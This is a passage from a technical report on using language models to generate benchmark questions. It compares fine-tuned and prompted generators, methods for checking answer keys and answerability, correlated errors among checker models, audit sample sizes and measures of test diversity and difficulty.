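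The bigger problem is that Llama 3 70B was used for nearly every step of this comparison. It wrote the small model's training data and the questions that the small model had to match, then labelled and rated both sets. If Llama fails to detect a certain kind of vague question, it will write such questions, the small model will learn to write them too, and Llama will rate the results highly. The close ratings are good evidence that the small model imitates Llama well, but weak evidence that either model writes good test items, since no person rated the generated pairs. The search experiments also used only the public datasets' own questions, so the generated ones were never used as a test.

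### Fine-tuned generators in 2025 and 2026

A fine-tuned generator can also be large. Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2025), in *MultiOCR-QA*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to write questions on old documents that libraries had scanned and converted to text. They wanted factoid questions and said untuned models also produce many open-ended ones. They trained a separate copy for English, French and German on human-written reading questions, 24,464 of them for English. Each copy first extracted answers, then wrote a question for each one.

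Native speakers rated 100 question-answer pairs per language from 1 to 5. Answer correctness averaged 3.75 in English, 3.30 in French and 1.59 in German. Piryani and colleagues attribute the German result to scanning errors that remained in the text after correction. The English score is weak evidence of the generator's quality, because 10,000 of the 10,875 English pairs came from an older dataset, and a random sample of 100 would include only about eight new ones. The team also did not try the same instructions on an untuned model, so the effect of fine-tuning is unclear.

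Amini, Ahmadi and colleagues had much less training data in *Prompting Strategies for Language Model-Based Item Generation in K-12 Education* (2025). They fine-tuned Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on 80% of a set of 268 human-written multiple-choice questions about prefixes, suffixes and other word parts. They used LoRA to train only 0.147% of the parameters, on one GPU.

One study compared a fine-tuned Gemma with GPT-3.5, which was only prompted. Gemma's questions generally matched the intended skill and school level better, while GPT-3.5's were more fluent. One of GPT-3.5's questions asked which word uses "mis-" to mean doing something the wrong way. The key was "misuse", but "misconduct" was also an option and arguably fits just as well. However, GPT-3.5 received only a bare instruction, although Gemma had improved a lot when its prompt took it through the task in steps.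 GPT-3.5 was also already old in 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how Gemma would compare with a current model.

*Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* compares fine-tuned generators of 4 and 8 billion parameters with newer prompted models. The generators write questions that help another model find facts in medical documents. The score is the F1 of the facts found, averaged over four datasets and five answering models. Fine-tuning raised both generators from about 53 to 62.7. Prompted Gemini 3.1 scored 60.1, GPT-5.2 scored 54.9, and human-written questions scored 61.3. The 62.7 is the best of three training mixes for each model. With a single mix for all four datasets, the fine-tuned generators scored 62.3 and 61.3, so their lead over Gemini is small. Outside medicine, fine-tuning clearly helped on one dataset, hurt on another and made little difference on a third.

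*A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026), from another IBM group, reports the largest gap. The group trained models to notice when a user's question is ambiguous and to ask what the user meant. After LoRA training on 3,509 examples, a model with 3 billion parameters classified 96.6% of the test questions correctly, up from 64.8%. GPT-4o classified 79.4% correctly, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol 73.1%.

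GPT-5.6 Sol caught 93.3% of the ambiguous questions, more than the fine-tuned model did, but it lost points by flagging clear ones, especially those that only looked ambiguous. The line between clear and ambiguous is partly a matter of convention. The small model was trained on thousands of examples of where the annotators drew it, while the large models had only written rules. The test questions also came from the same process as the training examples. However, fine-tuning also did better in a smaller trial in banking and telecommunications, which were not in the training data. A test builder with a firm idea of what counts as ambiguous could probably train a useful filter this way.

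Some recent generators learn by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many outputs and training favours those that earn a high reward. This can help when fine-tuning on examples doesn't. *IntelliAsk* (2026), a study of the questions that reviewers ask about research papers, reports that fine-tuning on examples taught the model to copy reviewers' style but not to ground its questions in evidence, and that rewards based on human preferences worked better. On a scale up to 3, people gave the resulting 32-billion-parameter model 0.66, compared with 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.80 for OpenAI's o3 and 1.57 for human reviewers.

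Other rewards depend on whether models can answer the questions. In *SPICE* (2025), a single model writes questions from documents and tries to answer them, and the reward for a question is highest when half of the model's answers are right. *CasePlay* (2026) applies a similar idea to medical case reports and adds a reward for quality. Both aim to produce training data. A question that a model gets right half the time could just have a wrong answer key.

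### How most recent tests are made

Prompted models wrote most of the recent tests in this report. Prompting has an advantage when there are few training examples. *MultiWikiQA* (Smart, 2025) used a prompted model to write 1,220,757 items in 306 languages from Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning a generator in the usual way would have required human-written questions in each language, or a model that could transfer the skill from another language. People checked questions in 30 of the languages, but only for how natural they sounded.

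Teams that prompt a large model to write benchmark items usually add a check on its output. The pipeline in *Mostly Reading* (2026) has Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 write questions and answers, compares them with the source by string matching, and tries again if the match fails. In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of knowledge about India, Gemini 2.5 Flash writes the items and then scores them on nine points. Three people then review every item that passes.

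In *Autodata*, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta (2026) built an agent that repeatedly revises a question. They had Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, write questions about computer science papers, and had a weak and a strong model answer them. On questions written from a single prompt, the weak model averaged 0.677 and the strong model 0.696. After revision, the averages were 0.458 and 0.772. Part of that gap results from selection, because the agent accepted only questions with a gap of at least 0.20.

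### Cost and privacy

The 15 minutes on a laptop don't include producing the training data. With the statement method, a factoid item takes three calls to Llama, one each for the theme, the statements and the question. A test of 1,000 such items on separate passages would take about 3,000 calls. The training data had three types of question on each of about 12,000 passages. Even if the team reused the theme and statements for all three types, producing the data would have taken seven calls per passage, or about 84,000 in total.

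Training a generator for a single test of ordinary size therefore makes little financial sense. A fine-tuned generator becomes worthwhile when someone else has already trained it, or when a team needs questions continually, for example on every new document a company produces. It also compares better with an expensive prompting method, such as that of Kulikov and colleagues, which needed an average of 6.59 rounds for each accepted question, with several attempts at answering it in every round.

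Privacy is a good reason to run a model locally, but a local model doesn't need fine-tuning. In *Accurate RAG*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2025) prompted an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B to write questions from a company's own documents, then had it answer them and dropped those it could not answer. They used the questions for training, but a hospital could produce test questions the same way without sending its records to anyone. *Generate-Then-Validate* (2025) uses an even smaller model, Microsoft's Phi-2, to write and check educational questions on a single GPU, also without fine-tuning.

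A question about a patient record may reveal what the record contains, so the finished test may be unsafe to share even if the generator is kept in-house. *Diverse And Private Synthetic Datasets Generation for RAG evaluation* (2025) therefore makes privacy a goal for the questions themselves.

### Format and reproducibility

Fine-tuning used to be the reliable way to get output in a fixed format. When the IBM team tried Ragas, a popular tool that generates RAG tests through a series of prompts, many of the questions it produced with Llama 3 70B contained parts of the prompt. With Llama 2 70B, the program kept crashing, and the team had to switch to a third model. Current models follow instructions much better, and a script can reject badly formatted items, so format alone is now a weak reason to fine-tune.

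Fine-tuning still helps with preferences that are hard to put into words, as with the ambiguous questions in He and colleagues' study. Fine-tuning may also need few examples, since Amini and colleagues started with 268.

A team that keeps a copy of its fine-tuned model can run it again years later, whereas a company that hosts a model can change or withdraw it. A downloaded model such as Llama avoids this problem whether or not anyone has fine-tuned it. Even an unchanged model may write different questions on a second run, because programs usually add some randomness. People who want to repeat an evaluation need the finished questions and keys, not the generator. Being able to rerun the generator matters mainly for extending the test or replacing leaked questions.

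### Which makes fewer mistakes?

A direct comparison would have people count the wrong answer keys and unanswerable questions that a fine-tuned generator and a current large model produce from the same passages. None of the studies above did this. The IBM team used Llama as the judge, Piryani and colleagues had no prompted model to compare with, and Amini and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an older model. The two studies in which small models beat recent large ones instead measured how well the models found facts and recognized ambiguity.

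For ordinary factoid questions, a current large model is probably the safer choice. Llama 3 70B wrote fewer unanswerable questions than the small model distilled from it, and large models have improved a great deal since 2024. A small fine-tuned model has the best chance of outperforming a large prompted one on a narrow task with good examples, especially if the rules are hard to explain in a prompt.

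### What a generator inherits

A fine-tuned generator can take on habits from two sources: the model it started as, and whoever wrote its training examples.

| Generator | Starting model | Writer of the training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Teixeira de Lima and colleagues | Flan-T5-large (Google) | Llama 3 70B (Meta) |
| Piryani and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | People |
| Amini and colleagues | Gemma 2B (Google) | People |
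| *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* | Qwen3 4B and 8B (Alibaba) | GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) |
| He and colleagues | Granite 3B (IBM) | People and Mistral-Large-3, with human review |

A generator's name can mislead. Flan-T5, in the first row, is a Google model, but this version learned from Meta's Llama which facts to ask about and how to phrase the questions, which matters if a Llama model later takes the test. Both generators also got lower ratings for how well the passage answered their summary questions. The small model may have learned this weakness from Llama, although summary questions may just be harder to write.

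A student model can do better than its teacher. In *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries*, small models trained on GPT-OSS-120B's questions scored 62.7, while GPT-OSS-120B itself scored 45.7 when it wrote questions from the documents alone. It had the correct answers when it wrote the training questions. A program then tested each set of questions, had GPT-OSS-120B revise it, and kept the best version. This selection removed many of the teacher's mistakes, but it may not have removed the teacher's style or its bias toward certain facts.

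*Ask-E* (2026) describes a way to train a question generator without a stronger teacher. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model writes mathematics questions, and two models no better than it try to answer them. The generator earns the full reward when exactly one of them succeeds, and it never sees their answers. This rules out copying from a larger model, but the generator still starts out as a Qwen model, and its reward depends on which questions are difficult for those two models.

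## Checking that a question can be answered and that its key is right

A generator can write a fluent question and store the wrong answer with it, or store the right answer to a question that nobody could understand. For an item to work in a closed-book factoid test, five things must be true:

1. The passage supports the key.
2. The question makes sense without the passage.
3. Only one answer fits the question.
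4. The answer will not change with time.
5. The passage itself is true.

In an open-book test, the question doesn't have to name its subject, and an answer that matches the passage is correct even if the passage is out of date. In a RAG test, the question must identify its subject so that the system can find the right document, but correctness is still judged against the documents.

### Items that fail

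The table below includes three of the sample items that Shakeri and colleagues printed, which their generator wrote from medical abstracts, film plots and web pages. Calderon and colleagues give the film festival question as an example of what to avoid. The last row uses a passage by Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), who deliberately wrote false statements for *MISLEADQA*, a test of how easily misleading text causes a model to make errors.

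| Condition | Item that fails it | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The passage supports the key | "What was the 95% confidence range of the mutation analysis?" (87.1–99.9%) | The abstract gives this range for how specific a gene marker is, not for a mutation analysis |
| The question makes sense alone | "What is the name of the foreman at the farm?" (Bud) | Nothing identifies the film |
| Only one answer fits | "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" (*There's Still Tomorrow*) | Several films could have premiered there |
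| The answer will not change | "Who is the head coach of the Tampa Bay Lightning?" (Jon Cooper) | The page describes the 2018–19 season, and hockey teams change coaches |
| The passage is true | What was Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1997? ($5.15) | The passage gives $5.15, but the real rate was $4.25 |

Adding a few words can fix some of these questions. Calderon and colleagues suggest "Which film directed by Paola Cortellesi premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?", and the hockey question only needs a season. Finding the bad questions is harder. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) dropped questions containing words such as "currently" or "now". A script can do this, but it would miss the hockey question, which has no such word.

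The Nebraska item is the most difficult case. Its question is clear, specifies a date and has one answer, and its passage supports the key, so nobody can find the fault by comparing the question, key and passage.

### Testing the World Series item

The World Series item is mostly sound. Its question, "when did the red sox first go to the world series", names its subject, and the date of a first appearance doesn't change. Its answer, 1903, is right.

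The passage may not support the generator's substitution of "Red Sox" for "boston". The text that Alberti and colleagues print mentions only "boston", and Boston had two major-league teams in 1903. The team that played in that year's World Series took the name Red Sox a few years later, so the substitution was correct, but it relied on knowledge that the printed text doesn't contain. A strict reviewer with only that text would have to look up the team's name or reject the item.

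The word "when" is a smaller problem, because "1903" and "October 1903" are both right. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*, tell question writers to avoid "when" and "where" and to ask "which year" or "which city" instead. Their benchmark has 2,147 short factual questions in nine languages, and every question had to meet six criteria:

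| Criterion | World Series item |
|---|---|
| Question and key match the fact taken from the source | Only if "boston" means the Red Sox |
| The question contains everything needed to answer it | Passes |
| The question is not trivial and doesn't give away its answer | Passes |
| The answer is a verifiable fact, not an opinion | Passes |
| The answer stays valid over time | Passes |
| The question has a single, unambiguous answer | Fails until "when" becomes "in which year" |

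None of the six criteria tests whether the source is true, but the team's procedure partly covers that. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the questions from Wikipedia and then filtered them using the criteria. Two native speakers answered each remaining question without seeing the key, using a search engine if necessary, and cited their sources. The team kept a question only if both answers matched the key.

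Even so, one of the examples that Jiang and colleagues print asks who received the Pulitzer Prize in 1932, with the key "Pearl S. Buck". Buck won the prize for the novel, but there are several Pulitzer Prizes each year, and General John J. Pershing won the one for history. Two annotators who both think of Buck will confirm the key without noticing that the question has other answers.

### The round-trip check

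A round-trip check does something similar with models. In Alberti and colleagues' version, it begins once the first two models have picked "1903" and written the World Series question:

1. A third model gets the passage and the question, but not the key, and answers "1903".
2. A program compares this answer with the key and keeps the item because they match.

If the third model had answered "the pittsburgh pirates", the program would have discarded the item.

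The third model has the passage, so the check mainly tests whether the passage supports the key. A competent model would answer "Bud" to the question about the foreman, "Jon Cooper" to the one about the coach and "$5.15" to the one about Nebraska, so all three bad items would pass. The film festival question would also pass if the passage mentioned only one film.

Alberti and colleagues generated items from 8 million stretches of text. The check kept 2.4 million (30%) of the items written by models trained on SQuAD2 and 3.2 million (40%) of those written by models trained on Natural Questions. When the team inspected a sample by hand, 39% of the 46 kept items were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 discarded items.

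These percentages are enough to work out roughly what the check achieved. Suppose it keeps 300 of 1,000 items:

| | Items | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 300 | 117 | 183 |
| Discarded | 700 | 112 | 588 |
| Total | 1,000 | 229 | 771 |

About 23% of the items were correct before filtering. The check removed three quarters of the wrong items but also about half of the correct ones, and most of the remaining items were still wrong. If the check had kept 40% of the items, the share correct before filtering would be 25%, and 62% of the correct items would have survived.

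The samples were small. With 46 items, a result of 39% is compatible with a true rate from 26% to 54%, and the 16% with a rate from 8% to 29%. The models also date from 2019, so the calculation illustrates how a filter works but provides little evidence about current generators.

### Current error rates

Several projects had people check generated items. *CARTE* (2026) is a multiple-choice test about the regions of France. *DRBENCHER* (2026) asks questions that require several look-ups and a calculation. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) turns the stated objectives of medical reviews into questions. For *MeditronFO* (2026), a project to build medical models, a clinician examined a sample of the generated training data.

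| Source | Items checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *CARTE* | 1,092 | 88.8% correct, 7.2% incorrect, 3.9% uncertain |
| *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* | 100 | 92% faithful to the source, 96% clear and answerable |
| *DRBENCHER* | 354 | 76% valid |
| *MeditronFO* | 60 | 10% with a factual error, 16.7% ambiguous |

*DisastQA* (2026), a test on disaster management, reports factual inaccuracies in 15% to 20% of its model-written drafts and ambiguous wording in 10% to 15%.

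These projects counted different things as errors, so their percentages are not strictly comparable with each other or with those from 2019. Still, the improvement is far too large to be explained by different definitions. A team that prompts a good current model for simple factual questions can probably expect around one item in ten to be faulty before any filtering, and more if the questions are complicated.

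Some of the remaining errors come from the database, so a better generator would have made them too. *DRBENCHER*'s 76% rises to 84% if we exclude questions whose database entry was wrong or out of date.

Well-checked human-written tests have lower error rates than this. For *ListQA* (2026), people wrote the questions and a second annotator validated each one. A later audit of 481 questions found errors in eight, or 1.7%.

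### When two models make the same mistake

If a second model checks the key, its agreement is only useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. Two models judge the same set of false statements. The first accepts a share p₁ of them and the second a share p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is then:

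p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model accepts 10% of false statements. If their errors are independent, both models accept only 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 0.01 + 0.36 × 0.09, or 4.2%. With a correlation of 1, both accept the same 10%, so the second model catches none of the false statements that the first one accepts.

Gorbett and colleagues measured the 0.36 as an average over pairs from the same model family, such as two Llama models. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity rather than its written answer. For pairs from different families the average was 0.26, which would lower the shared errors in the example from 4.2% to 3.3%. But if the model from the other family is less accurate and accepts 20% of false statements, the shared errors would rise to 5.1%.

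Their measurements show much the same thing. Choosing a partner from another family lowered the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the verdicts, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Accuracy therefore seems to matter more than family when choosing a checker. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) gives slightly more support for mixing families. Its detector, which also read the models' internal activity, caught more errors at equal size with a verifier from a different series. Within a series, larger verifiers did better.

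One drawback of accurate models is that they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among three wrong options. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, even after accounting for models that shared a developer. Models answering in their own words have more ways to be wrong, so they probably give the same wrong answer less often, but a confusing passage can still lead them to the same mistake.

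In the extreme case, a model checks its own items. Samuel, Aynaou and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, had GPT-4 write passages, questions and answers, and then answer the questions again. They kept the items where the two answers matched. This catches careless slips, but an item still passes if GPT-4 misunderstands something the same way both times. GPT-4 had also invented the passages, so the check could not show whether they were true.

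Samuel and colleagues measured the effect of filtering only by training another model on the items. When GPT-4 was given one example, filtering raised exact match on questions about COVID-19 from 30.8% to 31.9%, but lowered it on questions about policies from 32.2% to 30.8%. With two examples, filtering slightly lowered both scores. Filtering also reduces the amount of training data, so we can't tell from these results whether the keys improved.

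*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models as checkers of answers to questions about medical images. All six were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves. Asking one model the same question many times doesn't solve this problem, because the model can repeat the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 50 answers per question on hard science and mathematics problems. In one comparison, the answers to 77% of the science questions were highly consistent, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

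Some teams now use different models to write and judge questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026) uses a separate model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, "so that no model judges its own questions". This is sensible, and it also matters for fairness, because a wrong key gives credit to any examinee that shares the generator's mistake. But human review is still needed. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) used Qwen to write questions for a system built on GPT models, then ran four automatic checks, including one on the numbers in each question. An experienced internist still corrected 40 of the 160 questions.

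### Using the generator's own probabilities

Round-trip checks require running another model over every item. Shakeri and colleagues avoided that with likelihood filtering, which uses probabilities that the generator computes anyway. When the model writes the question first, the score of an item is:

score = Σ log P(aᵢ | c, q)

The sum runs over the answer's tokens aᵢ, where c is the passage and q is the question. Each probability is also conditioned on the answer tokens before it. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the score is log 0.72, or about −0.33. The team generated ten items per passage and kept the five with the highest scores.

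A question-answering model trained on the unfiltered data scored 47.1% exact match on real Google searches. With likelihood filtering the score was 52.6%, and with a round-trip check it was 53.1%. Across the four datasets tested, each filter gave the higher score on two.

Likelihood filtering has weaknesses as a method for building a test. The score measures how confident the generator is, so confident mistakes get through. If the filter keeps the best five of ten items, a passage with ten bad items still supplies five. Every extra token also lowers the sum, which favors short answers, though that suits a factoid test.

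The scores were also noisy. When Shakeri and colleagues sorted the items by score and averaged them in groups of 200, groups with high scores showed close agreement between the key and a question-answering model. But keeping only items with perfect agreement would have required a threshold so high that it removed the vast majority of items. The score is useful for little more than choosing which candidates to look at first.

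### Several solvers

Another approach is to have several strong models answer each question and then check the questions where the models disagree with the key. Calderon and colleagues did this with four models from Google and OpenAI. They had ten questions or completion tasks for each fact, and flagged a fact if all four models failed at least one of the ten. They flagged 237 facts (10.7%), read them, and removed 43.

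Of the 237 flagged facts, 194 were fine and had produced hard questions. Automatically deleting every question the models failed would have removed many of the test's most useful items.

The team also examined 50 facts that three of the four models had answered wrongly, and found three more errors. They did not report a similar check of facts where the models' answers matched the key. Some of those keys could be wrong in the same way as the models' answers, and agreement among solvers would not expose them. The 43 removals therefore include only the errors the team found and give little indication of how many remain.

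Before any of this, Calderon and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro with Google Search to answer each question. The program rejected a question if the response included a request for clarification, gave several answers or depended on interpretation. This removed 10.6% of the initial questions. A search can reveal a second film at the same festival that a round-trip check on the original passage would miss.

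When a solver's answer contradicts the key, someone has to work out which is wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts such cases into model errors, marking errors and benchmark faults. While *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test on office documents, was being built, reviewers similarly checked questions on which AI agents gave conflicting answers. They rewrote a question if two answers were equally good and corrected the key if an agent was right.

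When many models have taken a test, a key is also suspect if strong models tend to miss the question and weak ones get it right. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applied a statistical model based on this pattern to the answers of 114 models on seven existing benchmarks. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the others. However, few teams have answers from that many models before they publish a test.

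### Models as raters

A model can also read the passage, question and key and judge the item directly. This is more flexible than a round-trip check because the instructions can cover vagueness or changing facts, but it tends to reject many good items.

*RARE* (2026), a test for RAG systems, compared its model-based filters with the judgments of eight researchers. For the filter that checks questions, the researchers judged 120 items it had rejected and 120 it had passed. The filter caught 61 of the 73 bad items, but it also rejected 59 good ones. The two filters together missed 20 bad items, which is 8.3% of the 240 items they passed. *RARE* describes its errors as low because it counts those 20 misses against all 480 items judged, half of which the filters had rejected.

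The two model raters in *MeditronFO* each identified only three of the six factual errors that a clinician had found in 60 items. They did better as a general screen, catching nine and eight of the ten items the clinician rejected, but one of them also failed 17 of the 50 good items and the other failed 11.

Adding a second rater can discard valid items for little improvement. *PADMÉ* (2026) filtered labels identifying which of two AI agents did a task better, which is a different problem but allows the same calculation as for Alberti and colleagues' check. People checked 150 labels and found 110 valid. The first rater rejected 36, including 14 valid ones, which raised the share of valid labels from 73.3% to 84.2%. The second rejected ten more, including eight valid ones, and raised the share only to 84.6%. Together they kept 80% of the valid labels.

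Losing good items to a filter matters less for a test than for most other uses, since the generator can write more. The main risk is that the filter removes one kind of item, such as hard questions, more often than others.

### What people removed

Teams often use models or scripts to narrow down the candidate questions, then have people make the final decision. For *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues assembled 1,100 candidates from databases and existing question sets, with some help from GPT-6 Astra with the wording. GPT-6 Astra, in a fresh session, and Claude Opus 5.5 then screened them all. Neither model was among the six later tested on the benchmark.

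GPT-6 Astra flagged 118 items and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 239. Only 91 were on both lists, so 266 different items went to a human reviewer. The reviewer kept 155 of them and excluded 64. The other 47 needed revision or further checking, and the team left them out of the published test. More than half of the flagged items were false alarms, but the reviewer would have seen fewer of the problems with either model alone.

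The models flagged 168 of the 400 items based on natural questions whose answers depend on time or place, but none of the 400 items that the team built from official minimum-wage records, mostly with fixed templates.

Wang and colleagues excluded 745 questions from *IndustrialKnowEval* because answering them required the source document, though their keys may have been right. Two domain experts looked for such questions independently, and either could exclude a question. Reviewers removed another 1,477 for reasons such as ambiguity or gaps in the logic. In total, they rejected 4.9% of the 45,504 questions that had passed the automatic checks.

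*PROOF* (2026) generated 20,266 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Its quality check rejected 1,780 (8.8%) and rewrote 716. Reasons for rejection included broken templates, ambiguous or incorrect keys, and wording that gave away the answer.

These rejection rates don't show which tests are better. A high rate may mean that the generator was bad or the reviewers were strict, and a low rate may mean that the reviewers missed flawed questions.

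### How many items to audit

To find out how many errors remain, someone has to check a random sample of the finished test. The sample can be surprisingly small if the goal is only to rule out a high error rate. Suppose a share e of all items is wrong. The probability that n randomly chosen items are all correct is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate e is 5%, the probability of finding no errors in n = 59 items is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. An auditor who checks 59 items and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. For small error rates, n items without errors give an upper bound of about 3/n at the same confidence level.

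Each error the auditor finds raises the number needed. This table gives the sample sizes for 95% confidence:

| To show that the error rate is below | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The size of the test hardly affects how many items an auditor needs to check, unless the sample is a large part of the test. A test of a million items needs about the same size sample as one of ten thousand. The auditor should fix the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps checking until the results look good will get an upper bound on the error rate that is too low.

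If a generator's true error rate is around 10%, no sample will show that it is below 5%, so the useful question is how precisely to estimate it. The margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n), where e is the error rate and n is the number of items checked. For e = 10%, 100 items give a margin of about six percentage points and 400 items about three. The six factual errors in *MeditronFO*'s 60 items are compatible with an error rate anywhere from 5% to 20%. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that two of 100 question pairs were still ambiguous after filtering, which gives an interval of 0.6% to 7.0%. *ListQA*'s audit of 481 items still leaves a range of 0.8% to 3.2%.

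An audit's result covers only the faults that the auditors were able to find. Wang, Chu and colleagues had two annotators examine each of 150 items from *MISLEADQA*, and 149 passed. In the other, the question named Jamie Elliott but the text named James Harry Elliott. By the usual calculation, the rate of such faults is below 4%. But the annotators assumed that the source facts were correct and could not consult outside material. They would not have noticed a wrong figure in the minimum-wage records, so the audit gives no upper bound on the rate of errors of that kind.

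The sample must also represent the whole test. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) reports a check of 50 items from TriviaQA, a human-written trivia test. According to the key, a model had answered 25 of them correctly and 25 incorrectly. Three keys were wrong, all among the 25 items marked incorrect (12% of that group). That is 6% of the sample, but half of the sample came from the group where key errors are most likely. If the model had been marked wrong on 20% of the full test, the estimated share of wrong keys would be 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 0%, or 2.4%.

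## Diversity and difficulty of a generated test

A test can have two problems that checking its items one at a time can't reveal, even if every item is sound. The questions may cover too little, as a thousand correct questions about the founding dates of towns would. They may also be so easy that every examinee answers them all correctly, in which case the test can't show which examinee is better.

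### What can vary

A set of questions can vary in wording, topic, type or source passage but be uniform in another of these respects. When Teixeira de Lima and colleagues used a simple prompt, for instance, the questions covered many passages, but 95% asked for a single fact. Low diversity can also favour the generator if it later takes the test.

Source passages matter because an examinee's results on questions about the same passage tend to go together. An examinee that learned a lot about the 1903 World Series will probably know both who played and who won. If n questions come in groups of m, and results within a group have an average correlation of ρ, the test is about as precise as one with this many unrelated questions:

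n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a test has 1,000 questions, ten per passage, and scores on questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.2, it is about as precise as a test of 357 independent questions (1,000/2.8). A program with plenty of text can avoid this loss by writing one question on each of 1,000 passages.

People who write test questions also reuse sources. When Haas and colleagues required every SimpleQA question to have a different source document, the test shrank from 4,326 questions to 3,095. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score stayed within about a point of its original 55.1, so the removed questions had added little.

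### Measuring diversity

Compare two sets of four questions:

| Set | Questions |
|---|---|
| One fact | which author wrote Dracula; Dracula is by whom; whose book was Dracula; what novelist produced Dracula |
| Four facts | which author wrote Dracula; which author wrote Emma; which author wrote Ulysses; which author wrote Middlemarch |

Word entropy measures how evenly a set spreads its use of words. If p(w) is the share of all the words in the set that are the word w, then:

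H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

Each set has 16 words. In the one-fact set, "Dracula" makes up a quarter of them and 12 other words each occur once, so H = 1/4 × 2 + 12 × 1/16 × 4 = 3.5 bits. In the four-fact set, "which", "author" and "wrote" each make up a quarter and the four titles occur once each, so H = 3 × 1/4 × 2 + 4 × 1/16 × 4 = 2.5 bits.

Another measure is the share of neighbouring word pairs that are distinct. Each question has three pairs, so each set has 12. In the one-fact set, all 12 are distinct, so it scores 1. The four-fact set has only six distinct pairs, because "which author" and "author wrote" recur, so it scores 0.5.

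The one-fact set does better on both measures, but it is a much worse test. All four questions test whether someone knows that Bram Stoker wrote *Dracula*, so everyone scores either four or zero.

Embedding distance is a more reliable measure of diversity. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, and questions with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between lists x and y is √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)², and the score for the set is the average over all pairs. The *Dracula* questions should lie very close together. But the four-fact questions would also be fairly close, since they all ask who wrote a novel, even though a model can know one answer and not the next. A simple extra check is to sort the questions by correct answer and read any that share one.

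### Scoring a generated test on ten criteria

*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten criteria for generated tests and presents BenchMaker, a generator built to meet them. BenchMaker works from a short description of what the test should cover, without a source passage, so its answer keys depend on what the model knows and can work out.

| Criterion | Measure |
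|---|---|
| Correct keys | Ratings from a judge, OpenAI's o3-mini |
| Relevance to the task | Ratings from the same judge |
| Variety of words | Word entropy |
| Variety of meaning | Average embedding distance |
| Variety of behaviour | How often a model gets one of two questions right and the other wrong, averaged over models and pairs of questions |
| Control of difficulty | Rank correlation between the difficulty labels and the models' error rates |
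| Difficulty of the hardest questions | Average error rate on the hardest subset |
| Agreement with a human-written test | Pearson correlation between 21 models' scores on the two tests |
| Robustness | The same correlation, between tests generated from differently worded descriptions |
| Efficiency | Cost and time per question |

The judge, o3-mini, gave lower ratings when its own analysis was longer, and harder questions led to longer analyses. Yuan and colleagues found this on MATH, a set of human-written mathematics problems whose answer keys they assumed were correct. They used a regression to remove the effect of length, then set the human-written test's rating to 1, so a generated test can score above 1.

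They generated 500 questions per description, mostly with GPT-4o mini, and compared the results with MATH, with MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU) and with HellaSwag, a test of common sense. They added BenchMaker's parts to a plain prompt one at a time, on mathematics only:

| Version | Correct keys | Word entropy | Variety of behaviour | Control of difficulty | Error rate on hardest subset | Agreement with MATH |
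|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH itself | 1.000 | 8.0 | 0.363 | 0.178 | 65.2% | – |
| Plain prompt | 0.692 | 7.1 | 0.366 | 0.115 | 57.0% | 0.654 |
| With steps to vary the questions | 0.660 | 8.6 | 0.365 | 0.172 | 54.8% | 0.780 |
| With checks on the key | 0.987 | 8.7 | 0.372 | 0.202 | 43.4% | 0.851 |
| With better difficulty labels | 0.987 | 8.7 | 0.372 | 0.424 | 43.4% | 0.851 |
| Full BenchMaker | 0.922 | 8.9 | 0.407 | 0.450 | 65.0% | 0.931 |

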